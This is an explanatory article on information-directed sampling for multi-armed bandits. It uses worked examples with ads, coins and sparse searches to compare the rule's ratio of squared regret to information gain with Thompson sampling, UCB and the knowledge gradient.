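# Information-directed sampling: choosing actions by weighing regret against information gain

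## What problem does information-directed sampling address?

Information-directed sampling (IDS) is a rule for making a long series of decisions when the decision-maker does not know at the start which action is best and can find out only by acting. At each step, the rule weighs the reward an action is expected to lose, compared with the best action, against the information its outcome is expected to give about which action is best. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed IDS in 2014 and described it in full in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (2017). It belongs to decision theory and to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the results of their own actions.

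### The bandit problem and regret

The simplest setting for such decisions is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, which were once nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payout rates and learns about a machine only by playing it. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give the example of a website that shows each visitor one of several banner ads. Each ad has a fixed but unknown click rate. A click gives a reward of 1 and no click gives 0, and the goal is to get as many clicks as possible over a large number of visitors.

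Suppose the site has three ads. It has shown ads 1 and 2 a thousand times each and collected 600 and 400 clicks. Ad 3 is new, with one click from three showings. (Real click rates are far lower, but the arithmetic is the same.) Ad 2 is almost certainly worse than ad 1. Ad 3 has a poor record too, but three showings are too few to judge it by, and if it is the best of the three, the site would benefit from knowing that for as long as the site runs. Showing ad 1 exploits what the site has already learned, while showing ad 3 explores and probably loses clicks now.

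A Bayesian agent (the decision-maker, human or machine) handles this by assigning probabilities to the possible worlds, which here are the possible click rates. The probabilities it assigns before seeing data are its prior, and Bayes' rule uses the data to turn the prior into a posterior. The beta distribution, Beta(α, β), is convenient for click rates. Its mean is α/(α + β), and each click adds one to α while each miss adds one to β. Starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the three ads reach Beta(601, 401), Beta(401, 601) and Beta(2, 3), with means of about 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Ads 2 and 3 have nearly the same mean, but the distribution for ad 2 is concentrated close to 0.4, while the one for ad 3 spreads over most of the range.

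A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest posterior mean, would keep showing ad 1 and almost certainly never learn whether ad 3 is better. It can also settle on a bad action. If the true rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the agent starts with the third ad and gets two clicks, the untried ads still have a mean of 0.5. The agent stays with the third ad, and further data only confirm that its rate is well above 0.5. A common fix is to pick an ad at random in a small fraction of rounds. In the example with 600 and 400 clicks, this method tries ad 2 as often as ad 3, even though almost every trial of ad 2 is wasted.

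Regret measures the loss. In one round it is the mean reward of the best action minus the mean reward of the action taken, and it accumulates:

Regret(T) = Σ (θ_best − θ_taken), summed over rounds 1 to T,

where θ stands for an action's true mean reward. With true rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, every showing of the third ad adds 0.2. An agent that keeps making the same mistake has regret that grows in proportion to T. An agent that learns has regret that grows more slowly, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

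The agent cannot compute its regret because it does not know θ_best, but it can average regret over the worlds it thinks possible. Bayesian regret is cumulative regret averaged over the prior. Averaging over the current posterior instead gives the expected regret of taking an action now. For the three ads, treating ad 1's rate as exactly 0.6, the expected regret of showing ad 1 is about 0.02 clicks per visitor. In most of the possible worlds ad 1 is the best and showing it causes no regret, but in some ad 3 is better by a good margin. The expected regret of showing ad 3 is about 0.22. The smaller figure is still not negligible, because a site that never tries ad 3 again would lose nearly 20,000 clicks on average over a million visitors.

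Low Bayesian regret does not rule out high regret in some possible world. Russo and Van Roy (2014) point out in *Learning to Optimize via Posterior Sampling* that the two can differ greatly only if regret varies a lot from one possible world to another.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how to measure them

Suppose an agent has a coin that lands heads with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and thinks the two equally likely. The chance of heads on the first toss is then 1/2, the same as for a coin the agent knows to be fair. The agent learns nothing from tossing the fair coin, but twenty tosses of the other coin will usually be enough to tell which bias it has, and the agent can then bet on it at a profit.

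Uncertainty about a coin's bias is epistemic because it comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Even when the bias is known, the result of a toss is still uncertain, and no amount of data removes this aleatoric uncertainty. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, make the same distinction for an agent that plays an unfamiliar arcade game. The agent's uncertainty about the rules is epistemic, but if the game turns out to be Tetris, uncertainty about the random shape of the next piece is aleatoric. Only epistemic uncertainty gives a reason to explore, so an agent that explores wherever outcomes are unpredictable will waste effort on noise.

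To trade information against reward, the agent needs a number for it. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Certainty has an entropy of zero, and N equally likely possibilities have an entropy of ln N. In the ad example, the optimal action A* is the ad with the highest true click rate. Before any data, the three ads are equally likely to be A*, so its entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. After the data, ad 3 is the best only if its rate exceeds roughly 0.6, which has a probability of 0.18 under its Beta(2, 3) distribution. Ad 1 has a 0.82 probability of being the best, and ad 2 has practically none. The entropy of A* is now −0.82 ln 0.82 − 0.18 ln 0.18, or about 0.47 nats.

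Mutual information is the expected fall in the entropy of one quantity from observing another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the entropy of X that remains on average once Y is known. For the coin of unknown bias, the entropy of the bias before the toss is ln 2 = 0.69. After heads, the probabilities of the two biases are 3/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 0.56; after tails it is the same with the roles reversed. One toss therefore carries 0.69 − 0.56 = 0.13 nats about the bias. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same sum also splits the uncertainty about the toss itself: of its 0.69 nats, 0.56 are aleatoric and 0.13 epistemic. For the fair coin the split is 0.69 and zero.

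The same calculation applies to the ads. If the site shows ad 3 once more, the posterior probability that ad 3 is the best rises to 0.32 after a click and drops to 0.09 after a miss. A click raises the entropy of A* from 0.47 to 0.62 nats, leaving the agent less sure which ad is best, while a miss lowers it to 0.30. On average, the entropy falls by about 0.04 nats. This average fall is the information gain of showing ad 3, and it can never be negative because it is a mutual information. The information gain of showing ad 2 once more is practically zero.

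### Why agents use one-step rules

For a given prior and number of rounds, the policy with the lowest possible Bayesian regret is called the Bayes-optimal policy. In principle, dynamic programming can find it. In the last round, the greedy choice is optimal because the agent has no later rounds in which to use what it learns. The computation then works backwards through the earlier rounds. For every state of belief the agent might have reached, it adds each action's immediate reward to the value of the beliefs that action may lead to.

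The Bayes-optimal policy is hard to compute because there are so many possible states of belief. For the ads, a state of belief is a count of clicks and misses for each ad. After 1,000 visitors, three ads allow about 8.5 trillion combinations of counts, and ten ads allow about 10⁴⁰. When one action's outcome also gives information about the rewards of others, separate counts may not be enough to describe what the agent believes. Russo and Van Roy therefore regard computing the policy, or even storing it, as infeasible in general. But the British statistician John Gittins found an index for each arm that yields an optimal policy when the arms are independent and later rewards count for less, and computers can solve small click-or-no-click problems exactly.

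Most practical methods therefore choose each action from the current posterior alone, without planning further ahead. When many rounds remain, the Bayes-optimal action for a given posterior hardly depends on whether 100,000 rounds are left or 99,999, so it is reasonable to look for a rule that ignores the number of rounds left. Two such rules dominate the field, and researchers usually compare IDS with them.

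Thompson sampling takes each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. The agent does this without calculating those probabilities, by drawing one click rate at random from each ad's posterior and showing the ad with the highest draw. If the draws from Beta(601, 401), Beta(401, 601) and Beta(2, 3) are 0.61, 0.39 and 0.47, the visitor sees ad 1. If the draws for the next visitor are 0.59, 0.41 and 0.72, that visitor sees ad 3. The posterior of ad 3 then becomes Beta(3, 3) if the visitor clicks and Beta(2, 4) otherwise. Under the original posteriors, ad 3 has the highest draw about 18% of the time, and ad 2 almost never does. The agent draws a plausible click *rate*, not a simulated click, and Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of confusing the two. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains a small change that extends the method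 to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent flips a coin whose chance of success equals the reward, and updates on the result.

Thompson sampling dates from 1933, when William Thompson proposed it for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. Researchers mostly ignored it until around 2010, when experiments showed that it performs well.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules are deterministic. For each action, the agent computes an upper bound, the highest mean reward that is still plausible given the data, and it takes the action with the highest bound. The bound can be a high percentile of the posterior. At the 95th percentile, the three ads have bounds of about 0.63, 0.43 and 0.75, so the agent shows ad 3. One miss lowers that ad's bound to 0.66 and a second lowers it to 0.58, so the agent returns to ad 1. The agent may therefore choose an action because it has performed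 well or because it has been tried only a few times. Versions of UCB differ in how they build the bound, and their performance depends heavily on that choice. Bayes-UCB, for instance, uses the 1 − 1/t quantile in round t, so the percentile rises over time.

Both rules direct trials towards actions that could still be the best, but neither computes how much the agent would learn from an observation.

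### From the value of experiments to IDS

The idea of choosing experiments by the information they yield is much older than IDS. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley applied Claude Shannon's measure of information, devised for communication, to experiments. Given a prior over an unknown parameter, the information in an experiment is the amount by which its data is expected to reduce the entropy of that parameter. Statisticians still use the measure widely, including to design experiments and construct priors, according to *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010). Lindley was concerned with experiments meant to produce knowledge about the world rather than a decision. An agent trying to maximize reward needs to know only which action is best, and much of what it could learn about the world has no bearing on that.

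Engineers arrived at the narrower quantity while optimizing functions that are slow to evaluate. In car design, a single computer simulation of a crash could take up to 24 hours, so a search for the best design could run very few of them. Villemonteix, Vazquez and Walter (2006), in *An informational approach to the global optimization of expensive-to-evaluate functions*, proposed running each simulation where it was expected to most reduce the entropy of the *location* of the minimum. Their procedure models the unknown function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, and draws many functions that agree with the results so far. The lowest points of these functions give a distribution for where the true minimum lies. For each candidate point, the procedure then computes the entropy this distribution would have after each of ten possible results, and picks the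 point with the lowest average entropy. This is often not the point where the minimum most probably lies, since an evaluation elsewhere may give more information about its location. Hennig and Schuler later developed the same idea under the name entropy search.

Russo and Van Roy also use the mutual information between the optimal action and the next observation, but the earlier methods are for pure exploration, where only the final answer matters and not the results along the way. IDS has to earn reward while it learns, so it weighs information gain against regret by minimising the ratio of squared expected regret to information gain.

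They also widened the class of problems. The earlier work dealt with Gaussian processes over continuous spaces, where simpler rules such as UCB already do very well. IDS allows any relation between what the agent does, what it observes and what that implies about other actions. A commuter looking for the fastest way to work faces such a problem. One of the road networks that Russo and colleagues simulate has 184,756 possible routes, far too many to try one by one, but on each trip the commuter learns the travel time on every road along the way, and so learns something about every other route that uses any of those roads.

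Russo and Van Roy's third addition was a proof that the Bayesian regret of IDS is within a bound that depends on the entropy of the optimal action. Villemonteix and colleagues, and Hennig and Schuler, had offered their methods as heuristics, without guarantees. Russo and Van Roy presented a first version of their work at a conference in 2014 and published the journal version in 2018. In the journal version, they call IDS a design principle rather than an algorithm because it specifies a quantity to minimise at each step but not how to compute it for a particular problem.

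## How does the rule turn uncertainty into a choice of action?

### The information ratio

The quantity that IDS minimises at each step is the information ratio. The agent compares distributions over actions, not just single actions. A distribution π gives each action a the probability π(a), and its information ratio is

Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π).

Let Δ(π) = Σ π(a)Δ(a) be the expected regret of drawing an action from π, and g(π) = Σ π(a)g(a) the expected information gain about the optimal action A*. The agent finds the distribution that minimizes the ratio Δ(π)²/g(π), draws one action from it, observes the outcome and updates its posterior. It repeats this in the next round with the new posterior. Russo and Van Roy interpret the ratio as the squared regret incurred per bit learned about the optimal action.

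Both Δ and g come from the posterior. The expected regret of an action is

Δ(a) = E[reward of A*] − E[reward of a].

The expected reward of a is its posterior mean. To get the expected reward of A*, the agent takes the best action's mean reward in each possible world and averages these over the posterior. For the three ads in the earlier example, this average is about 0.62, which is 0.02 above the posterior mean of ad 1. Even the greedy action therefore has some expected regret until the agent is certain that no other action is better.

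The rule computes an action's information gain from the posterior, which gives the probability that each action is the best and the probability of each outcome. Aleatoric noise affects the choice only by reducing this gain, because noisier outcomes change the posterior less.

The choice does not depend on the units of reward or information. Counting rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies every ratio by 10,000, and measuring information in bits instead of nats multiplies every ratio by a different constant, so the same distribution still has the smallest ratio. The choice also does not depend on the number of rounds left, because the formula does not include it.

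### One known arm and one unknown arm

A problem with two arms, which Russo and Van Roy call "a known standard", is small enough to solve by hand. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent knows that its mean reward is 1/2. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 3/4 or 1/4. The agent assigns probability p to the higher value, so p is also the probability that arm 2 is the best action.

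If arm 2 is the good kind, each play of arm 1 loses 1/4 on average. If arm 2 is the bad kind, each play of arm 2 loses 1/4. The expected regrets are therefore

Δ(1) = p/4 and Δ(2) = (1 − p)/4.

Suppose p = 1/4. The regret is 0.0625 for arm 1 and 0.1875 for arm 2. Arm 1 has no information gain, because the agent already knows its mean and its outcomes are unrelated to arm 2. For arm 2, the entropy of A* before the play is 0.562 nats. A win, which has probability 0.375, would raise p to 1/2 and the entropy to 0.693. A loss would lower p to 0.1 and the entropy to 0.325. The average entropy after the play is 0.463, so the information gain of arm 2 is about 0.099 nats.

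| Probability of playing arm 2 | Expected regret | Information gain (nats) | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0.0625 | 0 | infinite |
| 1/4 (Thompson sampling) | 0.094 | 0.025 | 0.354 |
| 1/2 (IDS) | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.315 |
| 1 | 0.1875 | 0.099 | 0.354 |

Thompson sampling plays arm 2 a quarter of the time, because that is the probability that arm 2 is the best, whereas IDS plays it half the time. For a given posterior, IDS can never have a higher ratio than Thompson sampling, because IDS minimises the ratio over a set of distributions that includes the one Thompson sampling uses.

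The general answer takes a few lines of algebra. Let q be the probability of playing arm 2. The expected regret of the mixture is [p + q(1 − 2p)]/4 and its information gain is q·g(2), so

Ψ = [p + q(1 − 2p)]² / (16 q g(2)).

After expanding the square and dividing by q, the part that varies with q is p²/q + (1 − 2p)²q. One term falls as q rises and the other grows, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

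q = p/(1 − 2p).

This is below 1 when p is below 1/3. For higher p, the agent always plays arm 2, even though arm 1 has the higher posterior mean until p reaches 1/2.

Starting from p = 1/4, a win on arm 2 raises p to 1/2, and the agent then plays arm 2 again with certainty. A loss lowers p to 1/10, and the agent then plays arm 2 with probability 1/8. A second loss lowers p to 1/28 and the probability of playing arm 2 to 1/26. Thompson sampling would play arm 2 with probability 1/4 at the start, 1/10 after one loss and 1/28 after two. The two rules converge as p shrinks, because 1 − 2p approaches 1.

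The information gain of arm 2 has dropped out of the answer. Because arm 1 gives no information, the gain of any mixture is proportional to q, and the best q depends on the regrets alone:

q = Δ(1) / (Δ(2) − Δ(1)).

At this value, exploring doubles the agent's expected regret compared with always playing arm 1.

This form of the answer also shows that IDS depends on more than the probability that an arm is the best, which is all that matters under Thompson sampling. IDS also accounts for how much better the arm would be and the expected regret from trying it. The two methods converge at small p only because 3/4 and 1/4 are equally far from 1/2. If arm 2 paid either 0.9 or 0.4, with a 5% chance of the higher value, the expected regrets of arms 1 and 2 would be 0.02 and 0.095. The agent would then play arm 2 about 27% of the time under IDS, compared with 5% under Thompson sampling.

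IDS can also explore less than Thompson sampling. In the ad example, the site already knows ad 1's click rate almost exactly. Ad 3 has an expected regret of about 0.22 clicks, compared with about 0.02 for ad 1. Even if ad 3 is the best, it beats ad 1 by only about 0.11 clicks on average. IDS therefore shows ad 3 to about 10% of visitors, compared with 18% under Thompson sampling.

### Why the agent randomises

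A rule is stationary if its choice depends only on the posterior and not on the round number. Russo and Van Roy use the two arms to show that, for at least some priors, the regret of a stationary rule without randomness grows in proportion to time.

If such a rule picks arm 1 at some p above zero, the agent learns nothing, so p stays the same and the rule picks arm 1 in every later round. The expected regret is p/4 per round. If the rule instead picks arm 2 at every p above zero, the agent keeps playing arm 2 however badly it does, because losses make p very small but never exactly zero. The expected regret is then (1 − p)/4 per round.

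IDS avoids both failures because it plays arm 2 with a probability that is positive whenever p is positive and shrinks as p shrinks. If arm 2 is bad, losses outnumber wins by three to one in the long run, and the agent tries it less and less often. If arm 2 is good, the agent never abandons it, so it can recover from an unlucky start.

A rule can also avoid the problem by taking the round number into account. Bayes-UCB, for example, uses the 1 − 1/t quantile in round t, so its upper bound for arm 2 is 3/4 whenever p is greater than 1/t. If p is 0.1, the agent returns to arm 2 after round 10.

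The Bayes-optimal policy does not need to randomise either. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) studies the known-standard problem for an agent that discounts rewards by a factor γ for every round of delay. The optimal agent plays the uncertain arm while p is above a threshold, and switches permanently to the known arm when p falls below it. The threshold is below 1/2, and it falls as γ approaches 1 and later rewards count for more. This agent sometimes abandons a good arm after a bad start, but discounting limits how much reward it loses by doing so. Without discounting, the same mistake would add to regret in every later round.

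*Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (2018) considers problems where some actions give noisier observations than others. It includes a deterministic form of IDS that minimises the ratio over single actions only. If arm 1 is a known standard, playing it gives no information, so its ratio is infinite and the deterministic version would play arm 2 forever. This version is more reasonable where every action gives some information. In the paper's experiments, whether the randomised or the deterministic version had lower regret depended strongly on the choice of information measure.

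### Why the ratio squares the regret

It might seem more natural to minimise plain regret per unit of information, Δ(π)/g(π). For the two arms, this ratio is

[p/q + (1 − 2p)] / (4 g(2)),

which always falls as q rises. The agent would play arm 2 in every round, for ever, whatever it had seen. At p = 1/4, the unsquared ratio is 1.89 for playing arm 2 every time and 2.52 for playing it half the time.

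The same thing happens with any number of actions. Without the square, the regret per nat of a mixture always lies between the values for the actions in it, so no mixture can beat the action with the lowest value. An action that gives no information has infinite regret per nat, however small its regret. The agent would therefore keep accepting regret to gain information even when there was almost nothing left to learn.

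Squaring the regret favors gathering information a little at a time. Suppose first that arm 1 had no expected regret. Playing arm 2 with probability q would then have an expected regret of qΔ(2) and an information gain of q·g(2), so the ratio of squared regret to gain would be qΔ(2)²/g(2). Halving q would halve this ratio, so the agent would keep reducing q. But arm 1 does have some expected regret, and playing it yields no information. This regret raises the ratio more as q falls, and the best q balances the two effects.

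The agent must average the regrets before squaring. If it squared 0.0625 and 0.1875 separately and averaged the squares, no mixture could beat the best single action, and it would again play arm 2 forever. The square also allows a general bound under which regret grows no faster than the square root of time.

Other exponents above 1 also give a sensible balance. If the agent minimises Δ(π)^k/g(π), the same algebra gives

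q = p / [(k − 1)(1 − 2p)],

or 1 where this exceeds 1. At p = 1/4, an exponent of 3 lowers the probability of playing arm 2 from 1/2 to 1/4, and an exponent of 1.5 raises it to 1. *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* (2022), which applies IDS to choosing which items to label, leaves the exponent open and notes the same tendency: a higher exponent favours choices with lower immediate regret.

*Information Directed Sampling for Sparse Linear Bandits* (2021) repeats an earlier observation that the right exponent depends on how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. An exponent of 2 matches growth like √T, which is typical of bandits. In partial monitoring, a wider class of problems in which the agent may not see its own rewards, the best achievable growth is sometimes T^(2/3), and the matching exponent is 3. *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* (2020) describes an exponent of 2 as reasonable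 even in those problems. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, proved that IDS with the squared ratio achieves nearly the best possible worst-case rate in all linear partial monitoring games with finitely many actions.

The unsquared ratio can also work with a different measure of information. Hirling and colleagues use γ times the mutual information plus (1 − γ) times the current entropy of the agent's beliefs. Every action receives the entropy term, including the known arm, so the known arm's ratio is no longer infinite and the agent can stop exploring. With this measure and γ = 0.99, the unsquared version came closer to the optimal policy in most of the two-arm problems they examined than the squared version, which was too greedy. The objection to the unsquared ratio therefore applies to plain mutual information, which is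 zero for an uninformative action.

### Why two actions are enough

A distribution over K actions has K − 1 free probabilities, but searching over them for the lowest information ratio is not hard because the ratio is convex. Between any two distributions, its graph never rises above the straight line joining its values at those distributions, so any local minimum is also a global one.

The convexity comes from the function x²/y, with y positive. For any two points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) and any weight q between 0 and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

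[qx₁ + (1 − q)x₂]² ≤ [qy₁ + (1 − q)y₂] · [qx₁²/y₁ + (1 − q)x₂²/y₂].

Dividing both sides by qy₁ + (1 − q)y₂ gives the definition of convexity. Δ(π) and g(π) are both averages over π, so they are linear in π, and Ψ(π) is convex because x²/y is.

Russo and Van Roy also prove that the agent never needs to mix more than two actions. Let π* be a distribution with the smallest possible ratio, Ψ*, and let Δ* be its expected regret. No distribution has a ratio below Ψ*, so the difference

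Δ(π)² − Ψ* g(π)

is never negative, and it is zero at π*. This means that π* minimises the difference as well as the ratio. Putting a little more probability on action a changes the difference at the rate 2Δ*Δ(a) − Ψ*g(a). All the actions that π* uses must have the same rate, since otherwise the agent could lower the difference by moving probability from one of them to another. They therefore satisfy

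g(a) = constant + (2Δ*/Ψ*) Δ(a).

On a plot of information gain against regret, these actions all lie on one straight line. The agent can keep the two at the ends of the line and drop the rest. Some mixture of those two has the same average gain as π*, and because the points lie on a line, it also has the same average regret, so its ratio is also Ψ*.

To find the best mixture, the agent can check every pair of actions. If action 2 has both the higher regret and the higher gain, setting the derivative of the ratio to zero gives the best probability for it:

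q = Δ(1)/(Δ(2) − Δ(1)) − 2g(1)/(g(2) − g(1)).

The agent uses 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it exceeds 1. When g(1) is zero, this is the known-standard formula. When the safer action is also informative, the agent plays the other one less often. If each play of arm 1 gave 0.01 nats of information about arm 2, the agent at p = 1/4 would play arm 2 in 28% of rounds instead of half. If one action has both lower regret and higher gain, the agent plays only that action.

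With fifty actions, there are 1,225 pairs to check. In *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020) studied linear bandits, in which an action's mean reward is a weighted sum of its known features and the weights are unknown. They found that their regret bounds still hold if the agent considers only mixtures of the greedy action with one other action, which leaves 49 pairs. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026), for example, still searches all pairs. If no action has any information gain, the ratio is undefined, and the algorithm in that paper takes the action with the lowest expected regret.

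### The additive form

The difference in the two-action proof can also serve as an objective of its own. Russo and Van Roy propose a tunable version of IDS in which the agent minimises

Δ(π)² − λ g(π),

where λ is a fixed positive number. It sets how much squared regret the agent will accept for one nat of information, so a higher λ means more exploration.

For the two arms at p = 1/4, the best probability of playing arm 2 is about 3.18λ − 0.5, again kept between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the agent plays arm 2 in about one round out of seven. With λ = 0.315, it plays arm 2 half the time, as under IDS, and with λ above 0.47 it plays arm 2 every time. If λ is below about 0.16, the agent always plays arm 1 and learns nothing.

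The match at 0.315 occurs because that is the smallest information ratio available at p = 1/4. IDS makes the same choices as the additive form would if λ were reset in every round to the smallest ratio then available. For a fixed λ, Russo and Van Roy's guarantee of low regret requires λ to be at least as large as the smallest ratio in every round. For the two arms, that ratio rises towards 0.455 as p approaches zero, so a λ of 0.46 is enough. A much larger λ keeps the guarantee but is wasteful. With λ = 1 and a small p, the agent plays arm 2 more than three times as often as under IDS. The right λ also depends on the units of reward, so if all rewards are multiplied by 10, λ must be multiplied by 100.

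Some later work drops the square from the additive form. In *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which covers problems where actions have lasting effects, the agent maximises expected reward plus λ times information gain. This is easier to compute, but in a bandit, as with other stationary rules without randomness, the agent can permanently abandon a good arm. With λ = 2 and p = 1/4, the agent would try arm 2, since 0.375 + 2 × 0.099 is more than arm 1's 0.5. After one loss, the sum would be only 0.30 + 2 × 0.049, and the agent would return to arm 1 for good, even though a good arm 2 loses its first play a quarter of the time. The paper's guarantee requires λ to depend on the number of episodes, so the designer has to know roughly how long the agent will run.

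## What information does it seek that Thompson sampling ignores?

An agent using Thompson sampling takes each action with the probability that the action is the best, so it never takes an action that it knows cannot be the best. Neither does an agent using UCB, since the upper bound of such an action is always below that of some other action. This usually helps by keeping the agent from wasting trials on actions like ad 2 in the earlier example, but it also stops the agent from taking an action only for what the outcome would reveal about other actions. IDS can take an action that cannot be the best, and such an action may have a large information gain.

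Russo and Van Roy name three kinds of information that IDS treats differently from other rules. Indirect information concerns actions other than the one taken. Cumulating information improves a later decision, when the agent combines it with further observations, but not the next one. Irrelevant information concerns the world but has no bearing on which action is best, and IDS gives it no weight.

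### Indirect information

Suppose an agent has K ordinary actions, numbered 1 to K. One pays 1 and the rest pay 0, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the one that pays. The agent can also choose action 0, which pays 1/(2θ) if action θ is the one that pays 1. Action 0 pays at most 1/2, so it is never the best action, but its payment identifies which action is. For instance, a payment of 1/10 means that action 5 is the best.

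With K = 8, a Thompson sampling agent tries the ordinary actions in random order, and each miss rules out only one of them. The number of misses is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 7, so the agent averages 3.5 misses, each adding 1 to its regret. A UCB agent does no better, because it prefers any untried ordinary action, which might give a reward of 1, to action 0, which cannot. An IDS agent plays action 0 once to identify the winner, then plays the winner from then on.

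| First action | Expected regret | Information gain (nats) | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 0.83 | 2.08 | 0.33 |
| Any ordinary action | 0.875 | 0.38 | 2.03 |

Action 0 has both the lower expected regret and the higher information gain. Its mean reward is 0.17, against 0.125 for each ordinary action, and it has the highest mean whenever K is 4 or more, so a greedy agent would also start with it. The example shows what Thompson sampling excludes, but the agent gives up no immediate reward to learn. IDS would still choose action 0 if it had to give some up. If the reward from action 0 were only 1/(100θ), its expected regret would be almost 1, but its ratio would be 0.48, still far below the 2.03 of an ordinary action.

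Expected improvement, a popular rule for optimising functions that are slow to evaluate, also fails here. For each possible world, it takes the larger of the action's mean reward in that world and the best posterior mean so far, then averages these values to score the action. Action 0 scores 0.22 and each ordinary action scores 0.27, so the agent starts by guessing.

The gap widens in Russo and Van Roy's sparse linear bandit example. The agent knows that exactly one of d components has a nonzero weight, but not which one. An action is any set of components. The reward is 1 divided by the size of the set if the set contains that component, and 0 otherwise. The best action is the set containing only that component, so Thompson sampling and UCB agents test one component at a time. With d = 1,024, they make about 511 wrong guesses on average.

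A set of 512 components has an even chance of containing the special one, but the reward is then only 1/512. Its expected reward is 1/1,024, the same as for a single component, so testing half the components adds no expected regret in the first round. Testing half the components yields ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, the most that any yes-or-no result can yield. Testing one component yields 0.0077 nats, because the result is almost certain to be a miss. The information ratio is about 1.4 for the half set and 129 for the single component.

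An IDS agent therefore halves the set of candidates in every round and finds the special component in ten rounds. Its total expected regret is about 9, compared with about 511 for an agent that tests components one at a time.

Suppose a shop recommends ten products at a time to a customer who belongs to one of 100 types. The customer strongly prefers products made for their own type, picks one if it is shown, and leaves a review. If the shop knew the type, it would do best to show ten products for that type. A Thompson sampling or UCB agent therefore always shows ten products for a single type, and fails 49.5 times on average before it finds the right one. An IDS agent shows products for ten different types, and fails 4.5 times on average and never more than nine times.

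These examples have negligible noise, and the sparse one depends on this. If each reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the agent could hardly distinguish a reward of 1/512 from 0. Testing half the components would then yield roughly a thousand times less information than testing one, so IDS, like Thompson sampling, would test them one at a time. In general, IDS has the advantage of accounting for such changes through the information gain, while Thompson sampling excludes the larger sets with or without the noise.

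Noise does not always favour testing the most promising actions. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, give an example of a linear bandit with three actions and noisy rewards. One version has these features and true mean rewards:

| Action | Features | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0.99, 0.02) | 0.99 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 |

The agent does not know that the true weights are 1 and 0. A and B are so alike that telling them apart by playing them takes a very long time. Over n rounds, with a noise variance of 1, the agent needs about 2 ln(n)/0.01² plays of B to be confident that B is worse than A by 0.01. Each of these plays loses 0.01, so the total regret is about 200 ln(n).

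Playing C leads to much less regret overall. If the first weight is 1, B can beat A only if the second weight is above 0.5, and C measures the second weight directly. The agent needs about 2 ln(n)/0.5² plays of C, each of which loses 1, for a total regret of about 8 ln(n). An optimistic agent stops playing C as soon as it is clear that C is not the best action, before it has measured the second weight precisely enough to separate A from B. Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that no algorithm based on optimism or Thompson sampling achieves the best long-run rate in all such problems, and that the regret of such an algorithm can be higher by any factor. Their result applies to very long runs, so it does not by itself show how much an agent loses in a short one.

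*Information Directed Sampling for Sparse Linear Bandits* gives an example with fewer rounds than features. Some actions carry a fixed penalty but give data about many features at once, while the others have no penalty but involve only a few features each. The best achievable regret grows like n^(2/3), where n is the number of rounds, and an agent can reach that rate only by playing actions it already knows to be bad. The paper proves that an optimistic agent's regret can grow almost in proportion to n.

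### Cumulating information

Russo and Van Roy modify the sparse problem by adding an outside option that always gives a reward of 1/2. The agent knows that this option is not the best action, since the special component alone gives a reward of 1, and playing it yields no information. But until the agent has narrowed the candidates down to two, the outside option has the highest expected reward, so learning requires sacrificing immediate reward.

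With 1,024 components, the expected regret is 0.5 for the outside option and 0.999 for testing half the components. Because the outside option yields no information, the formula for a known standard applies, and the best probability of testing is

q = 0.5 / (0.999 − 0.5) = 1.002.

This is just above 1, so the agent tests in every round and never takes the outside option. If the outside option paid 0.6, the agent would take it in the first round with probability about one third.

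Over ten rounds of testing, the agent earns about 4 less than it would have from the outside option. It then earns 1 per round instead of 1/2, so it makes up the loss in eight more rounds.

The knowledge gradient rule also values information, but it measures that value by the effect on the next decision. Let V be the highest posterior mean reward of any action, which is the expected reward of the greedy choice. For each action, the agent computes how much one observation is expected to raise V, multiplies this by the number of rounds left, and adds the action's expected immediate reward. It then takes the action with the highest total.

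The knowledge gradient can use indirect information. In the example with eight ordinary actions, playing action 0 raises V from 0.17 to 1, so the agent plays it. With the outside option, however, V starts at 1/2. After the agent has tested half the components, 512 candidates remain, and the best guess among them has an expected reward of only 1/512, so the outside option is still the greedy choice and V is still 1/2. V rises only after the tenth halving, so the knowledge gradient gives the first halving a value of zero.

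Testing a single component has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the special one and raising V to 1, so its value is 1/2,048 per remaining round. This outweighs the outside option if more than 1,022 rounds remain, and the agent then searches one component at a time. With fewer rounds left, it takes the outside option and learns nothing.

| Rule | What the agent plays until it knows the answer | Expected total regret |
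|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The outside option, for ever | 0.5 per round |
| Thompson sampling | One component at a time | About 511 |
| Knowledge gradient (long run) | One component at a time | About 511 |
| IDS | Half the remaining candidates | About 9 |

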